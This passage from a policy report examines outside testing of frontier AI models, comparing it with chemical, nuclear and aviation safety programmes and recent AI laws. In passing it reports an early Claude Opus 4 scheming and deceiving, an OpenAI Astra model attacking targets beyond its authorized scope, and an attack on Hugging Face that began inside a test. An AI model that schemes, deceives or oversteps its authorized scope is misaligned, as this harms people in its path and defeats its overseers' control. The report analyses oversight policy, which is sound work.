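A narrow scope probably helps a partnership finish its work. METR could review one report in weeks, and the Hugging Face team had a manageable task with seven questions. But the parties can also narrow the work until it leaves out the most important question. For the safety of OpenAI's next model, knowing how training produced the behaviour would have been more useful than knowing whether the test contributed to it.

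An existing relationship doesn't guarantee access. UK AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 but did not receive Mythos 5.1 when the White House asked for American tests first. Relationships may also look more important than they are, because partners whose first project goes well are more likely to have a second.

Action is most clearly linked to how easy a fault is to fix. OpenAI repaired software flaws in a day, and Anthropic corrected its reports within weeks. Changing a model's tendency to attack targets it was told to leave alone is much harder, and no known change followed the Astra finding. Both the incentive model and Meyer and Rowan's work on organizations predict this pattern.

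Few companies would join a voluntary partnership that didn't benefit them, so a benefit to the developer does little to distinguish the partnerships that succeed from those that fail. Anthropic, too, could have gained something from a British test of Mythos 5.1.

The 2025 repairs suggest that testers can get a flaw fixed without a right to publish. Publication matters more for findings that a developer would prefer to play down. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence in May and UK AISI's Astra result are among the least flattering findings in the five groups, and the testers published their own accounts of both.

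This evidence comes from very few cases. Every detailed public finding concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, so we learn little about Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Much of the evidence that developers fixed problems also comes from the developers themselves, and those that ignore a confidential finding have no reason to announce it.

This makes success rates impossible to estimate. If developers describe only one repair after 40 evaluations, the public can't tell whether the evaluations led to one repair, 10 or 40. The US centre could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing, without technical details, how many of its evaluations found a serious fault and how many of those faults the developer fixed.

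### Has an outside finding delayed or stopped a release?

As of early December 2026, no public case clearly shows an external evaluator or government institute delaying or stopping a model's release. The nearest example is from 2025, when Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic reported the advice in the model's system card and released a later version that May. It said it already knew about some of these problems from its own tests and from other partners. Apollo may therefore have helped to stop the early version, but there is no sign that it delayed the launch.

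METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on models that were already in use, so its reviews came too late to affect the models' first release. In March 2026 METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not spent weeks in public use without a major incident. An evaluator that relies on evidence from public use can't determine beforehand whether a launch is safe.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the decision to OpenAI's own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. UK AISI had found similar behavior in the earlier Astra model, and its work may have made OpenAI look harder for the problem. OpenAI had also had several serious incidents by then, which could explain why it held back this model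 after releasing the earlier one.

Meta likewise attributed its delay of a Muse model to its own safety and security concerns. OpenAI paused training in August, after Hugging Face disclosed in July that it had been attacked. Outside information mattered in that case, but it came from the victim of the attack, and the pause affected training rather than a release. The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June did restrict a release, but the government has not said publicly whether a test led to them.

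The lack of a clear case doesn't prove that outside testing has failed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so it had no reason to call for a delay. A company might also postpone a launch by a few days to fix a fault without telling anyone. Astra is harder to explain this way, because UK AISI found a serious problem before the release. OpenAI may have had good reason to think its filters would contain the problem, but it would need to publish evidence from the same test with the filters on. Developers could also state in each system card whether an outside finding changed the launch date.

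## What sanctions and legal duties change

Developers could legally have ignored most of the outside findings they have received so far. A penalty for ignoring findings might make them act on more of them, or it might make them more guarded with the people who test their models. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and airlines have decades of experience with joint safety programmes, some with a strong regulator and some without.

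### Responsible Care had a code but no penalty

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but had never done so.

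*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

US law requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release in each year and each branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual releases, and a company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This let them compare companies' progress without penalizing a company for being large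 or for making products whose manufacture pollutes more.

Companies that polluted more than was normal for their sector were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully at the start. The study is therefore good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, but weak evidence that it slowed improvement.

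King and Lenox suggest that the programme gave poor performers a "smoke screen" because members looked alike from outside, which made it harder for neighbours and campaigners to identify the worst polluters. Developers in the earlier incentive model benefit in the same way when the public gives them equal credit for shallow and deep access.

Later research is mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants up to 2001, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among the studies that found such programmes counter-productive. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a more favourable result on accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. This may be because an explosion hurts the company responsible straight away, while slightly higher emissions may go unnoticed.

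The industry's programme made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

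AI developers increasingly share a reputation, as chemical companies did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in the midterm elections. But AI lacks a common public measure. King and Lenox could expose chemical companies' slow progress because every plant had to report the same chemicals in the same units. AI developers choose their own risk thresholds and many of their own tests, so outsiders can't rank them in a similar way.

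### How peer review, insurance and a regulator support INPO

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended such a body. INPO's inspectors have three sources of influence over a plant.

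The first is the judgement of peers. INPO's teams include experienced staff from other plants. They give each plant a numerical grade, according to slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO. The report is confidential, but it goes to people who can act on it. If managers don't fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington policy institute, lists changes of leadership and a plant shutdown among the possible results of INPO's pressure.

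The grade also affects the price and extent of a plant's insurance. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that INPO membership is therefore voluntary only in theory, because a plant without it would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all operators must contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. A careless operator can therefore cost the others money, which gives them a reason to want it inspected. Devanney is a harsh critic of the federal regulator and may understate its part in INPO's success.

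That regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is the last resort. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needs to go to the NRC, because plant managers who know it can do so usually prefer to settle matters privately. Confidentiality works here because the plant can't use it to avoid acting.

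INPO did not have this authority from the start. Some members challenged it in its first five years, and INPO became stronger only after senior executives reviewed its role. The evidence for its success is less rigorous than the evidence on Responsible Care. It comes largely from Joseph Rees's detailed study of the industry and from people who worked in it. Nobody can compare INPO's members with similar American plants that stayed out, and the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island.

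Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has only a few companies. But American power companies faced little competition when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations began, so one operator could lend inspectors to another without helping a rival. AI developers compete for customers and staff, and they have no shared insurance that makes one pay for another's accident. The US government can restrict a model, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls to block some of Anthropic's models. But it has no AI safety regulator with routine powers to inspect and shut down, like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over nuclear plants.

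Former senator Bob Graham, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, observed that both INPO and the chemical industry's programme followed a disaster. NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) quotes him urging the offshore oil industry to create a similar body. The commission wanted this body to work alongside stronger government regulation, World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. If AI developers take the Hugging Face attack as a similar warning and set up a joint inspectorate, it would also need a public authority to call on.

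### How airlines share data without fear of punishment

Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people in the United States. A White House commission then asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the rate of fatal airline accidents by 80% within a decade. Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to meet that goal.

CAST's members analyse data on accidents and near misses, agree on the main risks and choose remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily. Since 2007 they have had a larger pool of data called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, an outside nonprofit, analyses this pool, so an airline doesn't have to hand its records to a competitor.

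Airlines and pilots share safety information partly because the FAA limits how it can use it. The agency generally may not use data from an approved flight-monitoring programme to punish an airline or its crew, unless the data reveal a crime or a deliberate act. Pilots who voluntarily report their own mistakes have similar protection. If pilots descend too early towards a particular runway, for example, they can report it, and analysts can check whether other airlines' crews have made the same mistake there.

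Even with these protections, some operators were slow to join. When ASIAS had 45 airlines but only 15 members from one part of private and business aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that fear of data misuse was among the obstacles to recruiting more.

According to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. That left it at about a sixth of its earlier level. The figure needs some care:

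- The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and Oster, Strong and Zorn trace improvements in air safety to many sources.
- ASIAS's *About* gives the same 83 per cent for a different measure, the rate of fatal accidents, which CAST reported in 2007. A crash that kills 200 people and one that kills two count equally in an accident rate.
- The programme followed an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway.

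Shared data also don't help if nobody acts on them. CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators then found that the government already had data on thousands of earlier close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the same airport.

The Frontier Model Forum gives AI developers a channel for warnings, but it belongs to the companies that use it. Developers have no counterpart to MITRE that holds everyone's incident records and can report on the whole industry, and no general promise from regulators that candid reports won't lead to punishment. Airlines could also measure progress by the rate of fatal accidents, which is meaningful because there are millions of flights. Some of the disasters AI developers are trying to prevent have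 never happened, so they have no similar rate to track for those.

The FAA keeps its enforcement powers for everything outside the protected data. Its inspectors follow up to check that airlines are dealing with known risks. CAST is a voluntary programme inside a heavily regulated industry, which makes it a poor argument for leaving AI developers to cooperate without any legal duties.

### The 737 MAX passed a compulsory review

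The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about relying on legal duties alone. Airlines could not fly it until the FAA had certified it, a stricter requirement than US law sets for releasing an AI model. But the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Selected Boeing employees acted for the FAA while Boeing still paid them, and by late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to them.

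The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change. Boeing also had MCAS left out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

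A House of Representatives committee later found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about problems and did not report them. In a 2016 internal survey, nearly four in ten respondents reported undue pressure. Boeing also had a direct financial reason to avoid extra training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

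In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The possibility of such a large penalty had not prevented the crashes. A penalty deters a company only if its managers expect to be caught, and the FAA depended on Boeing for information. Congress responded to the crashes in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and making it unlawful for their supervisors to interfere with that work.

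AI testing already has this weakness, because developers control most of the evidence. But the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft or order it grounded, as it grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, and US authorities have no equivalent powers over AI models. If Congress required every AI model to have a safety certificate but let developers supply all the evidence, it would repeat much of what went wrong with the MAX.

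### What the first AI laws compel

Governments have begun to replace voluntary promises with duties. The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | What it compels | When it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission, which can appoint independent experts |
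| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents | Since January 2026 | The state, using what developers report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar publication duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | A new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits, among other duties | Audits from 2028 | An outside auditor |
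| Federal FRONTIER Act | A published framework, incident reports, yearly audits and, for the largest developers, continuing outside verification | Not yet law | Outside auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

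The EU's code of practice remains voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. Staying out therefore has a disadvantage, but the code still lacks the strict definition of taking part that the incentive model also required.

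It is too early to judge whether the threat of a fine has given evaluators deeper access. By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who assess severe risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it, but not if they report it to an outside evaluator. For example, an OpenAI engineer who told METR about a failed monitor could not rely on this protection, even though METR might understand the problem better than a state lawyer would.

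In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an audit, so a developer there will no longer be able to comply by disclosing that no outsider has checked its work.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size. All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model. A developer that had also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion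 of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

An auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass, much as it could under the White House Accord. A verifier would instead judge whether, given the developer's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the government after concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days.

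The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to record their doubts, which could partly offset their wish to please the developers, who would still choose them. The Gujarat audit experiment suggests that having an independent body assign verifiers would be safer.

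The largest penalties are high enough to matter to a big company. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue illegally keeps evaluators out for a year. A single year-long violation could cost it up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act, which allows fines of up to $1 million a day. The EU's maximum would be $600 million. A state penalty of $1 million would be 0.005 per cent of the company's revenue, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity and the risk of later lawsuits than on the fine.

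### Where the federal bill stood in December

The FRONTIER Act had not passed either house of Congress by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan released an outline of a different version on 19 November, after the Democrats won majorities in both houses. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

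The November outline differs from the July bill mainly in its treatment of state laws. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The November outline would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal one, but the full text was still unpublished at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

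The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill did not tie its limits on the states to its duties on developers. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could remain, leaving developers with fewer duties than before. Tying the two together would reduce this serious risk.

A law can easily miss the problem that prompted it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or stopped. But the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, the attack began inside a test and involved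 an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover such an attack, because it counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident.

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that two of the three speakers at a panel on 1 December did not expect a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. For now, state laws mostly require American developers to publish information, and the requirement for outside checks will not take effect for more than a year.

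### Would duties make developers less candid?

Critics of legal duties worry that engineers will stop speaking freely to evaluators once an answer can lead to a fine. Anthropic corrected its 2025 sabotage report after METR questioned one of the company's answers. If that answer could have led to a fine of $1 million a day, Anthropic's lawyers might have made it too vague to correct.

The FRONTIER Act increases the danger that incident reports will be used against the developers who file them. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports, and they could also sue developers for violations. Reporting an incident would not itself break the law, but the report might reveal that the developer had ignored its own framework. Aviation separates reporting from enforcement more by limiting the FAA's use of shared safety data. INPO keeps its nuclear plant reports confidential and goes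 to the regulator only in serious cases.

Both industries kept compulsory rules while getting this candour. Lawmakers could similarly protect prompt reports of mistakes and near misses, and penalize companies that hide an incident, lie about it or refuse to fix the cause. That would give a developer's lawyers a reason to encourage disclosure.

Voluntary partnerships haven't produced full candour either, as OpenAI's limits on staff interviews and METR's caution about redactions showed. Boeing's staff had a legal duty to be open with the FAA, but some feared their managers more. A legal duty on a company probably needs to come with protection for employees who speak up.

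### Would a law preserve weak tests?

When a law requires a specific test, companies have a reason to pass it and little reason to look for a better one. When Boeing assessed MCAS, it assumed, as official guidance allowed, that pilots would recognize and respond to a fault within about four seconds. Boeing kept that assumption in the safety case even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and found the result catastrophic.

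AI tests become outdated much faster than aircraft tests. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He represents companies that would have to pay for audits, but the gap he identified is real. King and Lenox found that a programme can include many management practices without changing the result that matters.

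The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. The government would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and a verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. That is better than writing a list of tests into the statute.

Its coverage rule is less flexible. The official in charge could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, in line with the estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite, then two years after a model just reached the threshold, another company could match it with an eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ calculations. The law would not cover the new model. Letting the official lower the threshold, or add models that show dangerous abilities in tests, would close this gap.

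### Are there enough auditors?

The shortage of auditors is the most practical objection. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor within a year of the act becoming law. The government would have the first 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, who would then have to prepare a detailed plan and prove that they are independent of the AI industry.

If each of the six signatories of the White House Accord needed a six-person team like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 specialists in total. METR could hardly supply them all from its small staff. Other firms could join the market, but the bill bars a firm from auditing a developer if either has a financial interest in the other. Regulators would have to decide whether that excludes a firm such as Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic.

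INPO eased its staff shortage by borrowing employees from the plants it inspected. AI developers could lend engineers too, but a company would be reluctant to let a rival's employee examine an unreleased model. The FAA instead delegated work to the manufacturer, and the 737 MAX showed the danger of doing that without enough people to supervise it.

Because auditors are scarce, it makes sense to begin with the largest developers and the most dangerous models, and to pay for training before the first deadline. Waiting for the market to grow by itself is harder to justify, because firms will hesitate to train auditors if no one has to hire them. Illinois has set a date that gives audit firms time to recruit, and developers now know they will need an auditor by 2028.
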